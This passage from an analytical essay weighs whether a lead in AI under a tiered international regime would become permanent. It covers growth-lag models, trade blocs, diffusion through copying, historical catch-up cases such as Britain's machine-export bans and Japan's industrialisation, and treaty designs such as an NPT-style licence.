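Under steady growth, the effect of a seven-month lag depends on the growth rate. At 2% annual growth, the leader's output is about 1.01 times the follower's. If output doubles every year, the ratio is 1.5, and if it doubles every month, the ratio is 128. Each ratio stays fixed unless growth accelerates or the lag lengthens. People who expect a permanent lead base their case mostly on accelerating growth, but a tiered regime could also lengthen the lag by cutting followers off from chips and know-how.

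### A model of delayed adoption

Poorer countries could fall far behind even without unlimited acceleration. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), makes this case, and Latham-Proença's note supplies the mathematics. Coefficient Giving assumes that AI raises growth in the frontier economies, including China, and that the rest of the developing world gets the same boost later.

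The delay comes from costs. In the model, an economy is a long list of tasks, and a firm automates a task once a machine is cheaper than a person. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year. An employer in Seattle saves $15,000 by replacing a worker who costs $65,000, but an employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, would lose $48,000 by replacing one who costs $2,000. Poorer countries also pay more to borrow, and many lack reliable power and experienced managers. Firms there automate later, as machines get cheaper. If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour as they do at the frontier, and their cost halves every three years, the lag is 3 × log₂(10), or about ten years. Latham-Proença checks this figure against the spread of earlier technologies and uses ten years as the central case.

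Let b(t) be the extra growth that AI brings at time t, and D the lag. The gap between adopting at once and adopting D years late is then

ln(ratio) = ∫ b(s) ds, taken from t − D to t.

The gap is the part of the growth boost that a prompt adopter has already received and a late one hasn't. In the central case, frontier growth rises from 2% to 18% over 15 years. The gap widens until year 25, when the late adopter also has the full 16 points of extra growth, and then stays at a ratio of e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95. Average income in the developing world would then be about a fifth of what immediate adoption would have brought, and any existing gap with rich countries would add to this shortfall. Coefficient Giving puts the present value of the lost income at about $1.2 quadrillion, compared with current world output of about $110 trillion a year.

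The result depends heavily on how far automation goes. If machines take over only three-quarters of the tasks people now do, growth peaks at 12.1% and the final ratio falls to about 2.7. If they take over half, growth peaks at 7.7% and the ratio is about 1.8. The 18% is a benchmark from the literature, and Latham-Proença doesn't offer it as a forecast. According to the post, most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth. In a rapid-progress scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts predicted roughly 5% growth in 2050, and at that rate a seven-month lag amounts to a gap of about 3%.

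The lag matters just as much. With the full 16-point boost and a lag of seven months instead of ten years, the final ratio is only 1.10. The fivefold gap therefore comes from a decade of slow deployment, and a few months' delay in research would produce a much smaller one. This suggests that, in a tiered regime, a rule against training frontier models may do much less damage than a rule or price that keeps excluded states from using them.

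In the model, the gap stops widening in year 25 but does not close. Latham-Proença says, however, that the model leaves both convergence and permanent lock-in possible. If fast growth continues everywhere, the gap stays near fivefold. If the boost is temporary, the late adopter keeps receiving it after the leader has slowed down, and the gap closes without intervention. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening. For convergence to happen at high growth rates, ideas that poor countries can copy freely would have to matter more than machines that somebody owns. Coefficient Giving hopes for that outcome but thinks it would be unwise to count on it.

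The assumption that followers eventually receive the full boost is generous to them. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that poor countries have often never finished adopting earlier technologies. Those that did catch up began with low-wage exports and reinvested what they earned, and AI may automate that work. The World Bank similarly warns that delayed adoption may leave developing countries with fewer chances to grow through exports, because machines threaten manufacturing jobs and generative AI disrupts services that workers can deliver online.

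Coefficient Giving concedes that the assumption is probably too optimistic. Relaxing it brings the model much closer to the critics' case, because a treaty that held excluded states below a fixed level of capability could permanently lower their ceiling. If automation stopped at three-quarters in those states but reached 100% in the leading ones, the extra growth would be about 10 points for the excluded states and 16 for the leaders. The gap would then double roughly every 12 years for as long as those rates lasted.

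### Trade and the 50% threshold

The hyperbolic model treats each country as a closed economy. But countries trade, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it began accelerating alone against a bloc of all other countries, that bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow it. This is why Forethought sets its threshold at half of world output.

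The United States and its allies already have that much between them. The United States might also get there alone. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take America to about 70%. If America's output, now a quarter of the world's, grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio would go from 25 against 75 to 200 against 75, which is a 73% share. China could pass the threshold too, particularly if building superintelligence takes a huge industrial effort.

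A bare majority gives a bloc less of an advantage than the threshold suggests. If a bloc starts with 51% of world output and grows on a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in year 50, it is only twice the size of the rest of the world two years before that point, and it passes 99% of world output in roughly the last week. A bloc that starts with 70% passes 90% with eight years left. The argument therefore holds only if the bloc starts with a large majority or growth keeps accelerating to extraordinary speeds.

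### Whether a leader could afford to cut itself off

No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips involves many countries, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about the machines that print them. Forethought accepts that a sudden break would be costly, but argues that even if output fell to a third of its previous level everywhere, a leader that began with more than 50% of world output would still be on course to outgrow the others. If the economy were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate trade on terms that preserve its advantage.

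This reply assumes that both sides would lose the same share of their output. If the leader has 60% of world output and a break cuts its economy to a third while the others fall only to a half, each side ends up with 20% of the original world total. Which side would lose more depends on who holds the scarce parts of the supply chain, and several of those parts are in countries that a tiered regime might exclude. Those countries' advantage would fade if the leader learned to make the parts itself.

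### Copying

Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection, because followers can copy discoveries that a leader has to make. Several Asian economies grew so fast in the twentieth century by copying. AI makes some copying easy. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Followers can also train on the output of models that a leader sells, or buy a robot or a phone and take it apart.

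Commercial incentives would also encourage American companies to use their AI abroad. AI supplies thinking, which is worth most when combined with factories, materials and workers, and most of these are outside the United States. An American system might therefore direct workers in an existing German factory to build better robots. Those robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If several American companies compete for the work, German firms might keep most of the gains. The US government could forbid the sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals.

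Followers may not be able to catch up by copying, because invention may speed up much more than copying does. Suppose engineers need six months to take apart a new product and learn to make it. If the leader's technology improves slowly, that delay is tolerable. If the leader's economy doubles every month, it is 64 times larger by the time the copy is ready, and the product is probably obsolete. Copiers start with more clues than inventors, and their best hope is to have strong AI of their own, or access to someone else's, so that copying speeds up as well. A regime that keeps strong AI away from excluded states works directly against this, so the restriction and the fast growth reinforce each other.

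Forethought also considers whether the leader might own the foreign factories or instruct its AIs not to help anyone copy. It leaves these questions open and says it is more uncertain about diffusion than about anything else in the analysis. Its conclusion requires a concerted effort to block diffusion, which would make the leader poorer in the short run and offend many Americans, who would dislike shutting out fellow democracies. Davidson thinks this effort might come from a bloc of allies extending today's export controls, or from a small group that seized power and used obedient AI to control trade.

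A tiered regime would supply some of this effort, but perhaps less than it seems. An agreement that bars excluded states from training frontier models does not cover the medicines, machine tools or robots that the leaders' models design. To outgrow everyone, the leaders would have to restrict those products as well, and keep restricting them while their own companies wanted to sell them. Those restrictions would conflict with any promise the regime had made to share the benefits of AI.

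A single company would find restraint easier than a country, since it can decline any sale that strengthens a rival. Forethought estimates that the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company with a monopoly on the best AI, starting with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery, would need nine doublings to overtake that total. If its monopoly lasted nine months, the machinery would have to double every month. Davidson thinks this is unlikely because he expects a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, though in a later edit he thought it somewhat more plausible. The calculation is mainly useful for showing how much a company with a short software lead would have to build.

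### Who would be left behind next

A group that breaks away also sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, nothing prevents 26 of the 51 from then doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer a rule against breaking away.

Forethought replies that groups take such risks anyway, as people who stage coups do, and that AI might make promises easier to enforce. It puts more weight on two other answers, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government can stop half its economy from splitting off. Neither would much reassure a smaller member of a leading bloc. Japan could help the United States outgrow China, and there would then be no government above the two allies to prevent the next split. The answers are also weak for a regime run jointly by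 Washington and Beijing, which share no ideology and would each have reason to fear being excluded next.

### Resources beyond Earth

Forethought's second argument is that a country could turn a temporary technical lead into a permanent share of the solar system's resources. Only about one billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that could collect the rest might raise its output by a factor of up to a billion, unless a shortage of materials limited it first.

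Claiming resources in space would increase the leader's advantage only if it could take more than its proportional share. A country with 60% of world output that can claim only 60% of the solar system keeps its lead but doesn't extend it. If arriving first allows it to claim nearly everything, a moderate lead becomes overwhelming. Forethought considers this plausible but doesn't try to settle whether it would happen. Other states could see what was at stake and try to stop the leader, or the leader might persuade them that it would respect their sovereignty.

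This is the strongest argument for literal permanence, but also the most remote, because it requires the lead to last until space industry is practical. It also weakens the claim that a country could become dominant without breaking any international norm, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from appropriating the moon and other celestial bodies. Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, which would be the most likely response to a territorial claim in space.

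### The permanent periphery

Leicht asks what would follow for the 193 countries that have no frontier developer to tax or regulate if AI keeps improving, American developers take most of the gains, and power goes to whoever can use the best systems. He assumes these premises and doesn't defend them at length.

Leicht starts from a fear common in San Francisco, that AI will divide society into owners and a permanent underclass. He thinks Americans have some protection against this because they elect the government that regulates the AI companies and can tax and redistribute their profits. A Brazilian or an Italian who loses work to an American AI system has no vote in American elections and no claim on American taxes. Inequality within a country can lead voters to correct it, but he sees no similar mechanism between countries.

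Countries without frontier AI would still feel its effects. Criminals could use it against them, and foreign competitors could use it to undercut their exporters. Meanwhile, American companies have reasons to ration access, since they worry about misuse, rivals training on their models' answers, and running short of computing power. Washington's restrictions in 2026 persuaded Leicht that the danger is real. He also doubts that followers can stay just behind the frontier, because the cost of computing power keeps rising and Chinese firms seem to be retreating from releasing their models openly.

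The most original part of the essay explains how a middle power could come to close its economy to foreign AI. Its government fears dependence, so it favours second-best domestic AI. Firms that have to use it become less competitive, so the government protects them too, and the protection spreads from one industry to the next. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered their industries and later reopened successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. A middle power that shut out foreign AI would be growing more slowly. Its exports would buy a shrinking share of world output, and the leading powers would have no interest in its second-best AI industry.

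Leicht has reservations about his own title. He says it is still unclear how large an advantage frontier systems have over those a few months older. Some of the benefits would also spill over to the periphery. He writes that "there are no permanent economic plays", since even the most dominant positions in history eventually lost their value. He means this as a warning to middle powers that rely on one strong industry, but it applies to the leaders as well. He thinks AI might be an exception because it helps to build its own successor, so the argument again depends on whether growth keeps accelerating.

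He also thinks middle powers can still avoid ending up on the periphery. A country could offer sites, electricity or money for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models that run there. The United States would hesitate to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. Countries that make lithography machines, memory chips or robots could strengthen their position in those markets, and others could build up manufacturing or biotechnology. Low-income countries have fewer assets to trade.

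None of these remedies involves building a national frontier model, which Leicht thinks middle powers couldn't do in a free market anyway. He most fears losing access. A tiered regime that took away only the right to develop frontier AI, and reliably guaranteed the right to use it, would therefore harm these countries less than critics suggest. A regime without that guarantee could put them on the periphery from the day they signed.

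An Indian version of the argument gives more weight to timing. *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down*, a mid-2026 Indian Express commentary by a writer at the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, rejects the hope that falling prices will gradually spread AI to everyone. It argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its outputs feed back in as inputs and because it affects thinking itself, so a follower's lag "hardens into a structural gap". On this view, the strategic contest would be over by the time markets had equalised access.

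In this view, India is under pressure from both the United States, which rations the best systems, and China, which offers cheaper open ones. India has plenty of software talent and a public pool of more than 34,000 AI chips, but it still imports the chips and needs more reliable power, data centres and long-term investment. The proposed response is to secure binding guarantees of access, produce chips domestically, and build closer ties with Europe and other middle powers.

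The commentary asserts that the advantage compounds but gives no measurements. The cheap Chinese models it describes also count against the claim, since they can spread capability to countries that Washington shuts out. But the warning has particular force coming from India, which could wait 34 years for the nuclear suppliers to relent because a small arsenal was enough for deterrence. If the value of AI depends on keeping close to the most advanced systems as they improve, a wait that long would leave India with far less to bargain with than it had in 1974.

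## The case that followers catch up

The arguments for a permanent lead assume that leaders will invent faster than followers can copy. In industrial history, followers have often copied faster than leaders invented, at least when they were able to use what they copied. Britain had the first industrial economy, and the United States overtook it within about a century. People who expect followers to catch up in AI think this pattern will probably hold. Economists have measured the pattern closely, and their results support it less strongly than the British example suggests.

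### Why a latecomer can grow faster

Copying usually costs less than discovery because the copier knows the thing can be done and can skip many of the failed attempts. Edwin Mansfield and two other economists measured the saving in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). For 48 new products, including drugs, chemicals and machinery, imitators spent on average about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% of the time. This saving is smaller than people tend to assume, and a follower needs capable engineers to get it.

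The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the classic account of latecomers in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, an essay from the early 1950s. A backward country can borrow a large stock of foreign technology, so once its industry starts to grow, it may grow very fast, using the newest equipment. It lacks much of what helped the pioneers, such as private savings and experienced entrepreneurs, but Gerschenkron argued that latecomers found substitutes. German banks raised the capital that English manufacturers had largely built up from their own profits. In Russia, which was poorer still, the state raised it through taxes. But he was writing about countries that eventually industrialised, and many others stayed backward for generations.

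In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps put the idea into an equation. Let T be the leader's level of technology, A the follower's, and c the follower's ability to absorb what it hasn't yet adopted, which they thought depended mainly on education. The follower's technology then grows at the rate

c × (T/A − 1).

A country far behind grows quickly because it has a lot to copy, then slows as it approaches the leader. If the leader grows at a steady rate g, the gap settles at T/A = 1 + g/c, where both grow equally fast. The table gives illustrative values, including the 18% fast-growth benchmark that Coefficient Giving used.

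| Leader's growth (g) | Follower's absorption (c) | Final ratio | Final lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 4% | 1.5 | 20 years |
| 18% | 4% | 5.5 | 9 years |
| 18% | 36% | 1.5 | 2 years |
| 18% | 1% | 19 | 16 years |

If AI speeds up invention but not absorption, the lag halves and the ratio still more than triples. If it speeds up both equally, as it might if followers had strong AI of their own, the ratio does not change. The fourth row shows the effect of a restriction that reduces absorption to a quarter of its old value. In every row the gap eventually stops widening, but only because g is constant.

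### Gains from wide use

An inventor's head start matters less if most of the gains come from using a technology throughout an economy. In his doctoral thesis, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2021) contrasts two accounts of how technology changes the balance of power. In the standard account, a country gains power by dominating innovation in a new industry and collecting monopoly profits. In Ding's alternative, the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most effectively through its economy. He explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that such a technology has potential users in nearly every sector, so the country that reaches more of them gains more.

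His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) applies this to three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first because it had many mechanics who could install and adapt machinery across trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the most productive economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to another. In the third, American policymakers of the 1980s feared that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power (Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024). Japan never overtook the United States, which Ding attributes to American firms putting computers to wider use.

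This is encouraging for an excluded state, which could do well with systems that other countries invented. But Ding's cases concern which of several advanced countries came first, so they are little evidence of how a poor country might join them. In the computing case, the leading inventor was also the best adopter, and when that happens diffusion helps to keep it in front. In a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that he was not offering a complete explanation of Britain's rise, only an account of how technology would have contributed if it was the driving force.

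Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar history to AI in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and add that this "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products as separate stages. A model can improve quickly while the later stages go slowly. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to one of their critics, explains that companies must turn a capability into products, organisations must change how they work, and both must deal with regulation. In a set of slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

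Electricity is the standard example. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get most of the productivity gains until the 1920s. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory around the flow of work.

If AI spreads like this, a leader that is a year ahead in its laboratories may be much less than a year ahead in output or military strength, and followers can adopt the finished methods while the leader is still reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose non-proliferation, which they call brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They would rather strengthen society's defences in many places.

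Critics object to comparing AI with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people moved on to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what they would move on to if machines replaced that too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies.

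I think both objections bear on the same weak point.

The speed limits in the essay come mostly from people having to learn, reorganise and give permission. AI that could do the reorganising would loosen some of those limits, though it would still have to wait for buildings, power lines and regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim concerns the later stages, so fast progress in the models doesn't refute it. Evidence that whole industries or armies had rebuilt themselves around AI within a few years would count heavily against it.

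### How long technologies have taken to spread

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to the internet, reached 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records rarely show when a country began to use a technology, so the two economists inferred the date from the shape of later growth. Comin and Hobijn (2008), a draft of the same paper, explains the method. Use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then flattens. Once they have adjusted for income, a country whose curve is still flattening quickly must have started later than one whose curve is already nearly straight. They first fitted this curve to American data, then estimated how late each other country had started using the technology.

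For steam and motor ships, the method gives 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japanese companies were running steamships well before 1901, so these dates are best read as summaries of how each country's use of the ships developed. The draft gives plausible and precise estimates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs that had enough data.

Adoption lags have fallen steadily. In the draft, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for every ten years later that a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The acceleration began long before digital technology, so it is harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of software.

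However, diffusion also includes how intensively countries use a technology after it arrives. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) also estimated this intensity of use, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The table applies their fitted trends to technologies from the start and end of the period.

| Year of invention | Western lag | Non-Western lag | Non-Western intensity of use, relative to Western |
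| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in arrival times shrank from 42 years to about three, while the proportional difference in use more than doubled. The second trend varies a lot by technology. For the internet, which they date to 1983, average intensity was closer to half the Western level, though that average includes the Western countries.

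Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in when countries adopted technologies and how intensively they used them accounted for about three-quarters of the widening. Late adoption accounted for about half of the widening in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use accounted for most of it in the twentieth. If intensity of use had not diverged, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged, so their result doesn't provide a remedy.

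This weakens the most common argument for catch-up, that followers get everything a few months later. For two hundred years, the lag shrank for most of the world while the power gap grew. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that within a typical technology countries converged by about 4% a year, fast enough to halve a gap in 17 years. But it also found that countries ranked much the same from one technology to the next. A country could be catching up in telephones while falling behind in computers.

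Newer evidence is more encouraging, though limited. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, extended the data to 31 technologies. The gap in use widened with each successive invention until 1990, then narrowed. But the post-1990 inventions are just three generations of mobile networks, and the data for them count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they use it.

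WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* notes that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, because the internet was already in place. But only 12% of Africans had access to 5G networks in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans. The report also found that the ability to build on other people's inventions remains concentrated in a few economies. American inventors take about three years to reuse a breakthrough from India, while Indian inventors take about eleven to reuse an American one. The countries best at copying are mostly those already ahead, which counts against the theory that copying helps the rest catch up.

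### Britain tries to keep its machines

For more than a century, Britain used laws to try to keep its technology from spreading abroad. An act of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad. An artisan who ignored an official warning to come home within six months could lose his British property and his status as a subject. Parliament later banned the export of textile tools and machines, first for wool and silk in 1750, then for cotton and linen in 1774.

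The best-known breach involved Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame, patented in 1769. Samuel Slater had apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill that used Arkwright's machines. He sailed for New York in 1789 without drawings or models, reportedly passing himself off as a farm worker. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought American copies that didn't work properly. He had the money and the materials, and lacked only someone who knew how the process worked. Slater rebuilt the machinery from memory with the help of local craftsmen, and it was spinning cotton by the end of 1790.

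The power loom spread in a similar way. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills between 1810 and 1812, and he and the mechanic Paul Moody had a working loom in Massachusetts by 1814. The English mechanic William Cockerill was building wool-spinning machines at Verviers, in what is now Belgium, by about 1800. The historian David Landes estimated in *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969) that at least two thousand skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825. Smugglers also sent machines abroad in pieces under false descriptions.

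British textile manufacturers supported the bans to keep machines from their competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell those machines. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824, began to license more machinery exports soon afterwards, and ended the remaining controls in 1843.

The laws may have caused some delay, but they were probably not the main reason most countries industrialised late. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that an early spinning machine was very profitable in Britain, where wages were high, but barely worth buying in France and unprofitable in India. Countries with cheap labour would have been slow to adopt it even if Britain had given it away.

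### How Japan caught up

Japan began industrialising later than the United States or Belgium, after Britain had given up its controls. It used every channel open to it. The government that took power in 1868 saw industry as a defence against colonisation. During the 1870s it employed several hundred foreign engineers, teachers and advisers at a time. It also sent officials and students to America and Europe. Henry Dyer, a Scottish engineer in his twenties, ran a new engineering college in Tokyo from 1873, and its graduates gradually took over from the foreigners.

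Japan acquired expertise along with foreign machines. In 1872 the government opened a silk mill at Tomioka with French equipment and French instructors, and women who trained there taught the methods elsewhere. Several small cotton mills struggled, but the Osaka Spinning Company succeeded on a larger scale after starting production in 1883. It bought 10,500 spindles from the English firm Platt Brothers, and its engineer, Takeo Yamanobe, had studied in London and worked in a Lancashire mill. The company ran its machines day and night with low-paid workers. By 1897 Japan was exporting more cotton yarn than it imported.

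Japanese engineers then began to improve what they had copied. Sakichi Toyoda and his son developed an automatic loom that could change shuttles without stopping. In 1929 Platt Brothers, which had supplied Japan's first large cotton mill 46 years earlier, bought rights to the loom.

Japan's economy as a whole took longer to catch up. In the 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn put Japan's income per person at 42% of the average for today's advanced economies in 1870, 56% in 1920, and 26% above the average in 1980. Over the same period, its delays in adopting new technologies fell from Latin American levels to about those of the United States. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore went further in less time. They had adopted many technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, yet their incomes grew about 6% a year from 1960 to 1995.

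### The countries that did not catch up

For most of the world, the gap that industrialisation opened lasted well over a century. Lant Pritchett, then an economist at the World Bank, measured it in *Divergence, Big Time* (1997). Poor countries have few reliable income figures from 1870, so he worked backwards from what people need to stay alive. If the poorest countries of his day had grown as fast as the United States since 1870, many would have started with annual incomes below $100 per person in 1985 prices. Pritchett put the minimum for survival at about $250, so they must have grown more slowly. He estimated that income per person in the richest country was about nine times that in the poorest in 1870 and about 45 times in 1990.

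The gap also gave industrial countries power over others. Steamships carried British guns up Chinese rivers in the war of 1839 to 1842. At Omdurman in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 men. By a common estimate, Europeans and their descendants controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. A temporary lead of some decades was enough for conquest, and the conquered countries then had governments with little interest in helping them compete.

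Most colonies became independent in the three decades after 1945, long before their incomes approached those of their former rulers. Two world wars had weakened the empires, and rifles and political organisation had spread to the people they governed. So political domination can end while the economic gap remains. But many colonies had waited several generations for independence, and a government that regrets a treaty after fifteen years would want a quicker remedy.

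Incomes began to converge in the 1990s. *Converging to Convergence* (2021), by Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You, found that poorer countries were falling behind by about 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 but catching up by about 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. At the later rate, halving the gap in the logarithm of income takes about a century, after which a country that started with a fifth of the leader's income would have a little under half of it. Even that may be too optimistic, since the World Bank reported in 2024 that about half of the poorest countries had been falling further behind since 2020.

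The record therefore supports the diffusion view only in part. Leaders have not been able to keep technologies to themselves, and some followers have overtaken them. But a country that just waits for technology to arrive has no good reason to expect to catch up within a lifetime.

### What a tiered regime would remove

Successful followers benefited from conditions that a restriction could take away, and the most vulnerable is the freedom to buy the machines. Osaka's mill owned its spindles, so its engineers could run them, repair them, take them apart and eventually design better ones. An excluded state that rents access to a model in a foreign data centre gets only the output, so it may learn a lot about using AI but very little about building it. If the regime also restricts advanced chips, as several proposals would, the state can't easily make up the loss with its own engineers, because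 nobody can build an advanced chip factory the way Slater could rebuild a spinning frame, with wood, iron and a good local blacksmith.

The Soviet bloc tried to copy Western computers without this freedom. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies controlled sales of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, and it began producing its versions in the early 1970s. By then IBM had moved on to a new series, and the Soviet computer industry never caught up. Central planning deserves much of the blame, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, but it does show that a large country with excellent mathematicians can know what to copy and still fall further behind.

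Experts would be harder to restrict. A tiered agreement might forbid leading states from helping other countries' frontier programmes, as the nuclear treaty forbids help with weapons, but a democracy would struggle to stop its researchers from emigrating. Britain couldn't stop its skilled workers from leaving even when it threatened to confiscate their property. Researchers who moved would take their knowledge with them, but they would need computing power to use it, so the leading states would have more control over them than Britain had over Slater.

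Some open trade would survive. Japan paid for its foreign machinery largely by exporting silk and later cotton goods, and a regime that restricted only frontier AI would still let followers export ordinary goods, at least those that AI had not already undercut.

Past followers also benefited from leaders that tolerated their progress or helped them. *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that after the Second World War the speed of adoption rose most in countries that received American aid and technical assistance. The United States gave this help for strategic reasons, since it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. Nineteenth-century Japan could choose among competing British, French, German and American suppliers. If the leading states agreed to withhold the same things, that competition would end for as long as they kept to the agreement. If they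 remained rivals, one of them might still find it useful to help an excluded state, as Washington did when it helped India regain access to nuclear trade.

How much of this a tiered regime removed would depend on what it restricted. If excluded states could buy, run and modify systems a little below the frontier, their engineers could still learn as Osaka's did, and their firms could still get most of the gains from wide use. If they were allowed only remote access that the leaders could withdraw, everything else would depend on the leaders' tolerance.

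## The case that the terms of the restriction decide the outcome

Some writers think that whether an AI lead can be reversed depends mainly on what a regime lets the leading states do after they sign. A treaty could license a few states to keep advancing while everyone else stops, set a ceiling that also binds the leaders, or move frontier development into one joint project and close the others. These arrangements differ in whether AI progress keeps speeding up further progress and in who owns the results.

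### The gap that would open anyway

A treaty is to blame only for the part of a gap that would not have opened without it, and that part may be smaller than critics assume. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare ways of governing technologies that could change the military balance. In one of the four outcomes they consider workable, a single state or company becomes dominant without any agreement, through economies of scale, a growing technical lead, or a temporary advantage that it locks in. They find this outcome the most ethically troubling of the four, but they don't consider it unlikely.

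They expect economies of scale because a model that costs millions of dollars to train may cost only a few cents per use. When the article appeared, rivals could still replicate most achievements within months, but according to the article, this would probably not last once discoveries began to compound.

Rising costs also exclude states from frontier AI, even without a treaty. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected in 2024 that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. The data centre would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, after investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. If that is roughly right, most states will never train a frontier model, whether or not they sign a treaty. The projection assumes that progress keeps depending on larger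 training runs, and a cheaper method would let more states compete.

Any objection to a tiered regime must therefore be that it widens the gap or takes away a remedy. An example shows how much the terms can matter. Suppose a state is two years behind the leaders and would stay two years behind without any restrictions. The table shows its position after fifteen years. If the state has stopped advancing, its lag is the time since the leaders were at its level.

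| Rule | Leading states | Excluded state | Lag after 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regime | Keep advancing | Follows two years behind | 2 years |
| Licence for the leaders | Keep advancing | Stops where it is | 17 years |
| Ceiling at the leaders' present level | Stop | Catches up, then stops | None |

In this example the licence adds fifteen years to the lag. If the leaders would have pulled ten years ahead without the licence, it adds only seven.

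A treaty could also remove a way for excluded states to catch up without changing the lag. It might outlaw a joint programme by several of those states, or end the kind of competition among suppliers that helped Japan industrialise.

Restrictions can slow the leaders too. A ceiling does so directly, and a licence might do so slightly, because leading companies would lose sales that could have paid for research. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that an actor far ahead has less reason to cut corners. But if the treaty licenses two rivals, they may keep racing each other.

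### A licence for a few

The arrangement that Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+ lets a club of major powers keep the technology, under some agreed norms for its use, and compensates the states that go without. They consider it the most feasible international option because the major powers keep their position and because tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than inspecting what a government does at home.

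The same features let the lead compound. The norms govern how members use AI, but nothing in the basic design stops members from improving it. Their companies own the results, though the club may grant others some access. The authors accept that entrusting transformative AI to a subset of nations would probably make a stratified international system unavoidable. They would soften this by guaranteeing excluded states a share of the economic benefits, perhaps through remote access to models. They leave open whether a state can get those benefits without having the technology or its main inputs.

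They also expect such a club to leak. Companies in the leading states want to sell to excluded customers, and governments overlook violations by their friends. After the Cold War, a weaker arrangement replaced CoCom's strict controls. Leaks would help some excluded states catch up, although a government on bad terms with the leaders might get nothing.

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified states could import the most advanced chips. An excluded state could therefore gain access by regulating its developers properly, whereas a treaty with a fixed list of permitted states would give it no way to do so. The agency would also have a duty to promote research and share benefits.

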